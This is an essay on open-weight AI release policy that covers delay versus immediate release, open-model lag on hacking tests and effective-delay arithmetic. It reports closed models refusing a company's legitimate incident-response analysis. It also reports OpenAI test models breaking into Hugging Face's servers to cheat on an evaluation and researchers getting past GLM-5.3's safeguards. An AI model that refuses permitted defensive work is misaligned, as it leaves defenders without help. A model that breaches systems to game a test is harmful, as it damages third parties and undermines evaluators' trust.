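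Supporters of restriction can point out that nuclear controls are useful though imperfect. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but most countries have never built one. Imperfect controls on AI might also reduce the number of malicious groups with a dangerous model. However, a country that builds a bomb arms only itself, whereas one leaked model can supply everybody. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a single discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat the controls, and that the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences.

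### Staying ahead of attackers

Some people argue that old capabilities matter little if defenders always have better ones. In Toner's 2025 examples, defenders could use a model at the level of GPT-6 to stop attacks by people using GPT-5, or use Claude 5 to develop vaccines against viruses designed with Claude 4. Policy would then have to protect only frontier models. Few organisations can afford to train these, so governments would not have to watch a growing number of people.

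Toner thinks this could work to some extent in some cases, but she sees it as one way to use an adaptation buffer, not as a reason to aim for nonproliferation. Alexander relies on a similar lead in his discussion of AI takeover. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If developers had made the closed models trustworthy, those models could use the six months to warn people and help them prepare.

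A lead like this protects only those who use it. A new model may find a flaw in a power company's software within an hour, but engineers still have to install the repair without interrupting the power supply. If developers restrict the newest models because they are dangerous, many hospitals and small firms will not have access either. A better model can also speed up the design of a vaccine, but the vaccine still needs to be tested on people and manufactured.

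### What still divides the two camps

Toner found that many supporters of nonproliferation want only a year or two of delay. These supporters usually worry about AI takeover at least as much as misuse, and they expect AI to advance so quickly that restrictions would matter only briefly. She suspects that they talk about hackers and terrorists because takeover sounds outlandish. Their listeners then think they want permanent and invasive controls. Alexander likewise knew of no AI safety organisation that had made opposing open weights its main work.

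The people Toner describes may agree with her about how long a delay should be but want it for a different purpose. Repairing a power company's software helps protect it against hackers but does little to keep an AI system under human control. People who fear an AI takeover want time for research on making AI systems trustworthy.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with Toner about how to handle misuse. Suppose a closed model in 2027 can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and society still has no adequate defence in 2029. They would still try to keep the capability away from malicious groups. Toner would expect this to fail, because too many people could train an equivalent model by then. She would put the effort into defences instead, even though they might not be ready in time. Her objection would be much weaker if the cost of training such a model stayed high.

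## The case for releasing without delay

Advocates of releasing capable models as soon as they are ready have different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should protect people mainly by strengthening society's defences, and should restrict models only in exceptional cases. Many technology companies and some security specialists think that holding models back hurts defenders more than attackers. Scott Alexander expects criminals to do real damage with open-weight models, but thinks campaigners cannot win restrictions until that happens. If researchers showed that AI helps attackers more than defenders, the companies' argument would be much weaker, but Alexander's would be almost unaffected.

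### Resilience through ordinary policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They applied this position to restrictions on AI companies in a 2026 essay for the same institute.

Some advocates of releasing without delay would put the main defences outside the AI model, because a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the model can't refuse one without refusing the other. Email filters, browser warnings and trained staff can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. A terrorist with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can track dangerous materials, and can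 ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in the controls before attackers do.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of computer security. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, once caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and repairing them more reliably, without people losing access to computers or the internet. Later, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs until it breaks, became far better than people at finding flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders could use them more effectively because they had fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, and that government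 action might have reduced the damage.

They do not rule out restrictions, but they want a stronger justification for what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary if it has more of these features:

- It responds to harm that people expect, rather than harm that has already happened.
- It limits people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product criminals misuse.
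- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

As an example of overreach, they cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Her first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

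Narayanan and Kapoor accept some temporary restrictions. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention that could give defenders more time if companies do it well. They also write that restricting access to advanced AI "might be helpful in the short run", although they expect open-weight models to catch up within months. In 2025 they recommended caution in promoting open releases, because these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advised governments to be ready to change course.

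A supporter of delay can agree with nearly all of this. Toner proposes many of the same defences, as do Bernardi and colleagues. A developer that holds back its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, acts on expected harm, but it doesn't restrict anyone else's products or bypass a legislature. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call the American government's record so far underwhelming, also explain that resilience takes a long time because governments have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. If the defences are late, immediate release exposes the schools and hospitals that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be at risk.

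The comparison with fuzzers may also understate the risk. Anthropic's Mythos might find five flaws in one program and combine them into a new attack, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, told Platformer that Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos, was "really necessary" because open-weight models would catch up in about six months.

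A government that is slow to build defences may waste the months that a delay provides. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a good objection to compulsory delay. An official would have to decide which models must wait and for how long, and would hold much the same licensing power that they oppose.

### Defenders need the same tools

Microsoft and 24 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The original signatories, listed in the copy on Nvidia's website, include Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks the signatories wanted to stop the American government from restricting open-weight models on safety grounds (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

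The signatories admit that modified versions of open models may be hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate their attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many independent teams can examine open models and develop safeguards for them.

The companies' commercial interests do not show who is right. NVIDIA sells chips used to run open models, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells closed models that compete with them. Google and OpenAI joined within days although they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

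In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security writer Joshua Saxe (2026) gives more detailed reasons to expect defenders to benefit. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so AI adds less to what they can do. Defenders are losing at present, so they have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly.

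Saxe also points out that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for a few years without transforming crime. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert likewise notes that earlier fears about AI and disinformation faded. Saxe doubts that attackers will rely much on closed models, whose developers can monitor and block them, when they can strip the safety training from an open one. He therefore wants developers to offer their best hacking models widely as monitored services, and he wants American companies to publish stronger weights. He concedes that stronger weights would help some attackers.

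Saxe is right that attackers already have capable open models, but a delay would hold back abilities that those models lack. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open release in July. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. An attacker with Kimi K3 would therefore still gain something from the weights of a better model.

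Defenders may also adopt AI more slowly than Saxe hopes. He wants them to remove administration pages that anyone on the internet can reach, require a second check at login, and update old software. Organisations could have done all of this years ago without AI, but many still have not, even though they have been losing to attackers for a long time.

Amodei disputes the general claim that wide access helps defenders more. In his reply on Anthropic's website, he agrees that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. He thinks the safety tests he wants to make mandatory should determine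 whether a model helps attackers or defenders more.

Developers can also give defenders access to a strong closed model without publishing its weights. Supporters of delay often rely on this option, but it requires developers to identify which users are defenders.

### When closed models refused to help

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into its servers to cheat. Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

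Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to reconstruct the attack by sending records of more than 17,000 events to closed models through commercial services. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

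The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, so the passwords and keys in the records never left the company. They finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

A delay would not have made GLM-5.2 unavailable, since Z.ai had already published it. An open model that trailed the best closed models was good enough for Hugging Face's needs. The company wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on closed models, and it advised others to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. Closed developers could also approve known defenders in advance and relax the filters for them.

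Advance approval helps only the defenders who apply for it. A small firm that discovers a break-in on a Saturday may have nobody to ask until Monday, and even with approval it would have to send stolen passwords to another company to use the model. Only downloadable weights avoid both problems. The further open models fall behind, the less they can help such a firm against attackers who steal a better model or bypass its safeguards.

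### Waiting for the first serious incident

Alexander disagrees with the letter's signatories about the danger, but he opposes campaigning for restrictions now because he expects the campaign to fail. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he describes supporters of open weights as a strong coalition, wholly convinced they are right, and argues that people who worry about AI would use up all their influence fighting them. He thinks the public acts only after a first disaster, and cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face attack as evidence.

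He would therefore state his expectations honestly and wait. He predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage and that governments will then ban the models. He would be shocked if defenders coped without a ban, but he thinks little would be lost by finding out, and that supporters of open weights deserve a chance because of the benefits.

Alexander's strongest objection to his own argument is that bioterrorism is so rare that a large attack could come before any small one. He replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough.

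Suppose terrorists attempt a biological attack once every two years on average, at random times, and AI takes 18 months to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that nobody tries during those 18 months is about 47 percent, or about 22 percent if AI also doubles the rate of attempts. Under these assumptions, his reply reduces the danger of having no warning, but a large danger remains. After a wave of hacking, governments might also restrict models that are good at hacking and overlook those that are good at biology.

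A developer can postpone its own release without any law, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Governments sometimes act early too. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 a month before the Hugging Face attack. But those were closed models from a single company, and a law that made every developer delay its open models would face opposition from the organisations that signed the July letter. Alexander is probably right that such a law has little chance at present. Supporters of delay could still draft one now, so that a government that panics after the first serious incident can pass something more limited than a complete ban.

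### What delay costs

Opponents of delay mainly argue that it deprives defenders of useful tools, gives a few companies more power, and lets foreign developers take over the market for open models.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Google found more potential flaws in open-source software after adding language models to its fuzzing tools. A volunteer who maintains such software may have neither Google's models nor the money for a closed service. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by giving early access to maintainers of important programs. But they have to find those people first, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider Project Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants too small to meet the need. The letter's signatories argue that ordinary users, such as hospitals, farms and small businesses, could also do routine work with a cheaper open model.

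The signatories also fear dependence on a few suppliers. If many services use the same closed model, one weakness exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Customers of a closed model may also find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapoor add that only the developer's own researchers get the deep access needed to study its safety. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns that safety rules could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Alexander's concern is freedom, since an open model is the only kind a user can truly own.

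A temporary delay does less of this damage than a ban, because a firm that can manage with last year's open models can still leave its closed supplier. But if developers always publish their best models a year late, firms that need the newest abilities will remain dependent on closed suppliers.

Saxe worries most about who would supply the open models. He asks readers to imagine that models under the Chinese government's indirect control do 80 percent of the AI work in liberal democracies and issue commands on the computers that keep society running. He thinks this danger far outweighs the help that stronger American weights would give attackers. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS criticised the signatories of the July letter for not mentioning China, whose developers make the most prominent open models.

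American developers could limit this disadvantage by publishing models about as capable as the best open ones and delaying only more capable models. Attackers would gain little from a model that roughly matches what they can already download, and customers would have an American alternative. But American open models would not overtake Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not also delay, customers who wanted the most capable open model would still choose a Chinese one.

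## How much time a delay buys

A developer that holds back its model's weights gains time only until somebody else publishes a model that can do the same things. If customers and attackers can download an equally capable Chinese model, they do not have to wait for an American one. To guess how much time a delay will gain, people usually start from how far open-weight models have trailed closed ones.

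### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. To measure it, testers give both kinds of model the same tasks, find the closed model with results equal to the open model's, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's.

In July 2026, AISI measured how far GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, lagged behind closed models at hacking. It gave each model 70 tasks and five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, so it was a little over four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the older Opus 4.5 and was five months behind.

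AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack on its own. Breaking into one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI has only a few such networks, so it trusts this result less than the one from the 70 tasks. Together, the two results give a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

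Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by three months on average, or about seven points on the index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months, or eight points, since January 2026.

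Anyone can estimate the lag between two models from the scores and release dates that Epoch publishes. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.9, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0. That puts GLM-5.1 eight months behind GPT-5, twice the average lag. But every score has a margin of error, and Epoch's range for GLM-5.1, 147.6 to 157.1, includes the 156.1 scored by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released only a month before GLM-5.1. An average over many models is more reliable than any single pair, but even the average is too rough to show that open models fell further behind between October and May. Epoch's scores also changed in that time. In October, Epoch compared the seven-point gap with the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the later scores those two models are less than three points apart.

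CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, to compare models that did not all take the same tests. On its scale, a model 400 points stronger has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one solves it about 91 percent of the time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, which puts it about four months behind. Its general ability is similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it six months behind.

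The lag can also be measured for a particular ability instead of a score. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August, has strong abilities of the same kind, which implies a lag of about five months. This measure fits the argument for delay best, since that argument is about fixed capabilities. But Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they had to judge how similar the two models are.

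Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry reported in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

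| Source | Date of the estimate | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 2026 | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
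| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | September 2026 | Building exploits unaided, GLM-5.3 | About 5 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

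### Why one model gets several figures

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Anthropic's customers were already using Fable 5 by mid-June, so on that test GLM-5.3 was at most about two months behind, while Epoch's hacking index puts it six to seven months behind. Some tests are too easy to show any lag. On three mathematics contests that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 and four other models, including Mythos Preview, all scored between 95 and 100 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one contest.

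Testers also have to decide how often a model must succeed before it counts as having an ability. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026. The two best closed models had completed it six and seven times in ten. Kimi K3 therefore had the ability if one success in ten is enough, but none of the tested open models had it if a model must succeed most of the time.

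The lower bar may be the right one for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each run has a 10 percent chance of success and the runs are independent, 22 runs give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no defenders, and on a real network somebody might notice the first few failures. K3 was also much weaker than the strongest models at the hardest part of exploit building. On 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, K3 never made the target run commands of its choosing, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

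Scores depend on how much effort testers put into getting a model to perform its best, which researchers call elicitation. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make its estimate of their lag slightly too long.

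The number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) used per task matters even more. According to The Decoder, Lyptus measured ability by the length of task, in an expert's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens per task and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, and the length of task the best models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Five times the budget was therefore equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than the whole lag between open and closed models. If open models respond to a larger budget in the same way, an attacker with money can use one to do what only the next generation of closed models can do on a small budget.

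Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs, although each DeepSeek run got less far.

The starting date is uncertain too. Developers use closed models internally before releasing them, so counting from the developer's first use gives a longer lag. A security firm outside Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, could not use Mythos Preview in April, so for that firm the lead of the best closed models began later. Abilities can also appear gradually. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 as following a progression that closed models began with GPT-5.2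 in December 2025. Counting from then gives a lag of about eight months instead of five. *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*, a summary of Epoch's work by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, warns that closed developers probably make the gap look smaller by keeping their most advanced models out of public tests.

Finally, a developer can make its model look better by training it on material close to the tests. This may happen by accident, because public test questions and answers end up in training data. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was only two months older, and Opus 4.8. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Pogorelec reports that Irregular found memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs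 it examined. A model that relies on memorised code may do much worse against a flaw that nobody has written about, but it can still harm an organisation that has not repaired an old, well-known flaw.

For policy on hacking, I would use the estimate from hacking tests, about four to seven months for recent models, rather than Epoch's estimate of three or four months, which is based on general ability. If attackers spend heavily, the hacking estimate is more likely to be too long than too short. AISI warns against applying its estimate to other dangers, such as biology, because it tested only hacking.

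All these figures also describe the past. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from the previous winter, but it could not say when an open model would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. If closed models suddenly improve, the gap in ability widens at once, but the measured lag in months does not reflect this until an open model catches up. The same lag in months also leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. On Epoch's furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If it rose steadily, a model seven months behind was about 36 percentage points behind.

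### The later date when a model runs at home

Most people cannot run the strongest open-weight models on their own computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on expensive data-centre chips. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, those weights take up 320 gigabytes, far more than the few tens of gigabytes a good gaming card holds.

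Epoch's newest estimate, from August 2025, is that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. This is faster than the couple of years Toner mentioned, and the estimate is already more than a year old. Epoch counts the year from the frontier model's release, so it includes the time open-weight models take to catch up. If they match a closed model after four to seven months, a version for home computers follows at most five to eight months later. On this trend, an ability that first appeared in April 2026 would reach gaming computers by April 2027. But Epoch measured general performance, and small models may take longer to become able to carry out a long attack.

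An attacker does not need to wait until a model can run on a gaming computer, because he can rent data-centre chips by the hour. Renting leaves a customer account and a payment record with a cloud company, which police can request afterwards. Running the model on a gaming computer leaves no such records. It also lets more people use the model, since anyone who already owns such a computer can do so without paying or opening an account.

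### Announced delay and effective delay

A developer that waits six months does not necessarily keep the capability from the public for six months. The effective delay is the time by which its decision postpones public access, after counting equivalent models from others. It depends on three dates:

- A is the date on which the developer could have published the weights.
- B is the date on which it does publish them.
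- C is the date on which somebody else first publishes an equivalent model.

The public gets the capability on B or C, whichever is earlier. The effective delay is therefore the earlier of B and C, minus A, and it is zero if C comes before A:

effective delay = max(0, min(B, C) − A)

Suppose a developer finishes a model that can build working exploits without human help. The developer could publish it on 1 March 2027 but decides to wait until 1 September.

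| Rival publishes an equivalent model on | Public first has the capability on | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 6 months |
| 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2027 | 3 months |
| 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 | None |

If the rival publishes in June and the developer still waits until September, the developer's customers lose three more months of use and defenders gain nothing. A developer can avoid this by reviewing its decision whenever a rival releases a model. DeepSeek's risk policy has this effect because it compares each model with models others have already published.

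The calculation gives very different results for different developers. For the owner of the best closed model, the lag is a rough guide to C, because an open equivalent would probably take some months to appear. Developers that already publish their models compete mainly with each other, so C can be much closer. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out on 16 June 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which did better on the same hacking tests, by 27 July. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 back until Christmas, the effective delay would have been about six weeks.

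Nobody knows C in advance, so a developer has to think in terms of chances. A given day of waiting helps only if no rival has published by that day. The expected effective delay is therefore the sum, over all the days of the planned delay, of the chance that no rival has published yet. Suppose the chance that a rival publishes is the same each month, and that on average it takes *m* months. The chance that nobody has published after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/*m*), and a planned delay of *T* months gains on average

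*m* × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)) months.

| Planned delay | Expected gain if a rival takes 4 months on average | Expected gain if a rival takes 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.1 months | 2.7 months |
| 6 months | 3.1 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |

If rivals are about four months away, extending a delay from six months to twelve gives society only about three more weeks to adapt, while the developer's customers wait six more months for the model. If rivals are a year away, the same extension gains nearly three months. These estimates assume that the chance of a rival release is the same every month. In reality it varies, because developers announce some releases in advance and a rival that has just released a model may need time to build a better one. But under most assumptions, the first months of a delay are the most likely to have an effect, because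 later months are more likely to come after a rival's release.

### What brings an equivalent model closer

Rivals can improve their models quickly without training new ones from scratch. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the further training done after the long initial stage. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and it scored more than twice as high on tests of building exploits. Z.ai wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected". If Z.ai misjudged its own model's progress, outsiders' predictions of C will probably be less accurate still.

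If a thief steals the weights and posts them online, the delay ends that day. If he keeps them or sells them to one government, the public still has to wait, but the delay no longer holds back whoever has the weights. A developer that delays a release to give defenders time therefore has to guard the weights throughout, and a longer delay also gives thieves more time to steal them.

Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI names distillation as one way Chinese and open-weight developers might compete with the frontier. How many months it saves is hard to measure, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. In a staged release, a developer that sells API access while holding back the weights gives its rivals answers to learn from, which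 may bring C closer. Limiting access to a small group of vetted users avoids most of this, but then fewer defenders can use the model.

C may even have passed without anyone noticing. An open-weight model that failed at an attack in a laboratory may succeed with a better prompt, a larger budget or more suitable tools. Lyptus's result for token budgets suggests that these changes can make a large difference. A developer should therefore compare its model with what determined people can do with the best open model, not only with that model's published scores.

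### When several developers wait

C is the earliest date on which anyone publishes an equivalent model, so one developer can end the delay for everyone. Suppose four developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous ability: W on 1 March 2027, X on 15 April, Y on 1 July and Z on 1 December.

| Developers that wait until 1 December | Public first has the capability on | Effective delay |
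|---|---|---|
| W | 15 April | 1.5 months |
| W and X | 1 July | 4 months |
| W, X and Y | 1 December | 9 months |

If X waits but W does not, X gains nothing, because the public already has W's model. X therefore has little reason to wait unless it knows that W will. W knows that its own delay will last only six weeks unless X waits too. Both might prefer nine months of preparation to none but still publish at once because neither trusts the other to wait. Several other developers did hold back their copies of GPT-2, but there was much less money in such models in 2019 than there is now.

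An agreement to delay open release only has to include the developers that could publish an equivalent model before the delay ends, which may be a handful of companies for the strongest models. That number grows each year as training an equivalent model gets cheaper. The most capable open-weight models come mostly from China, while the most capable closed ones come from the United States. An agreement among American companies alone would therefore do little to postpone the open release of any ability that Chinese open models are about to reach. A longer delay requires more members and gives each of them more time to withdraw.

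An agreement also needs a common test of whether two models are equally capable. CAISI and AISI could supply one, since they already run the same hacking tests on models from both countries. Without it, a developer that wanted to release its model openly could cite whichever benchmark makes a rival's open model look as good as its own.

### Z.ai's two weeks

In mid-August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later. According to Axios, Z.ai said the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that it wanted to test and strengthen its safety and security controls first. Axios also reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company could have expected some improvement, even if the size of it was a surprise. Z.ai nevertheless describes the model's hacking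 ability as "emergent", which implies that it appeared by itself.

During the two weeks, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and invited maintainers of open-source software to have a GLM model scan their code for flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking, and they keep that requirement in place. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's restriction was temporary. Once Z.ai had published the weights, anyone could use the model without registering.

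ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying an open release. Moonshot also planned a gap of up to 11 days between releasing Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and publishing its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, which reported those dates, did not mention a safety reason for the gap.

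The controls Z.ai worked on could do little to prevent misuse of downloaded copies. ChinaTechNews lists systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to the released weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

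For defenders, the effective delay was probably the full two weeks. *GLM-5.3* reports a score on exploitation tests more than double that of GLM-5.2, while Kimi K3, the strongest rival among open models, had scored only a third higher than GLM-5.2 on one such test. In September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The two weeks lengthened the time between Mythos Preview and its first open rival from about four and a half months to about five. If a security partner used GLM-5.3 to find a software flaw on the first day, there were 14 days for the partner to tell the maintainers and for them to write a repair and get it to users.

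## What defenders did between April and August 2026

For almost five months in 2026, selected defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview, and nobody could download an equivalent. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. This period is the best available test of whether defenders use a head start. It is a less direct test of delaying an open release, because Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Most of the gap came from the ordinary lag between closed and open models, and Z.ai's decision to wait added only two weeks.

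### The head start

Claude models could already find serious software flaws before April. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

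Mythos Preview was better still, especially at exploiting flaws after finding them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it continued the steady improvement on short hacking puzzles and did significantly better than earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. In June, Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, and called the model a major advance in that skill.

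The launch partners in Project Glasswing, the early-access programme, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI*. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

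Anthropic widened Project Glasswing in June, after about 50 initial partners had used the model for two months (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In April, Jeff Williams, the founder of the software security organisation OWASP, told Infosecurity Magazine that it was "highly questionable" whether Anthropic could limit malicious uses of the model.

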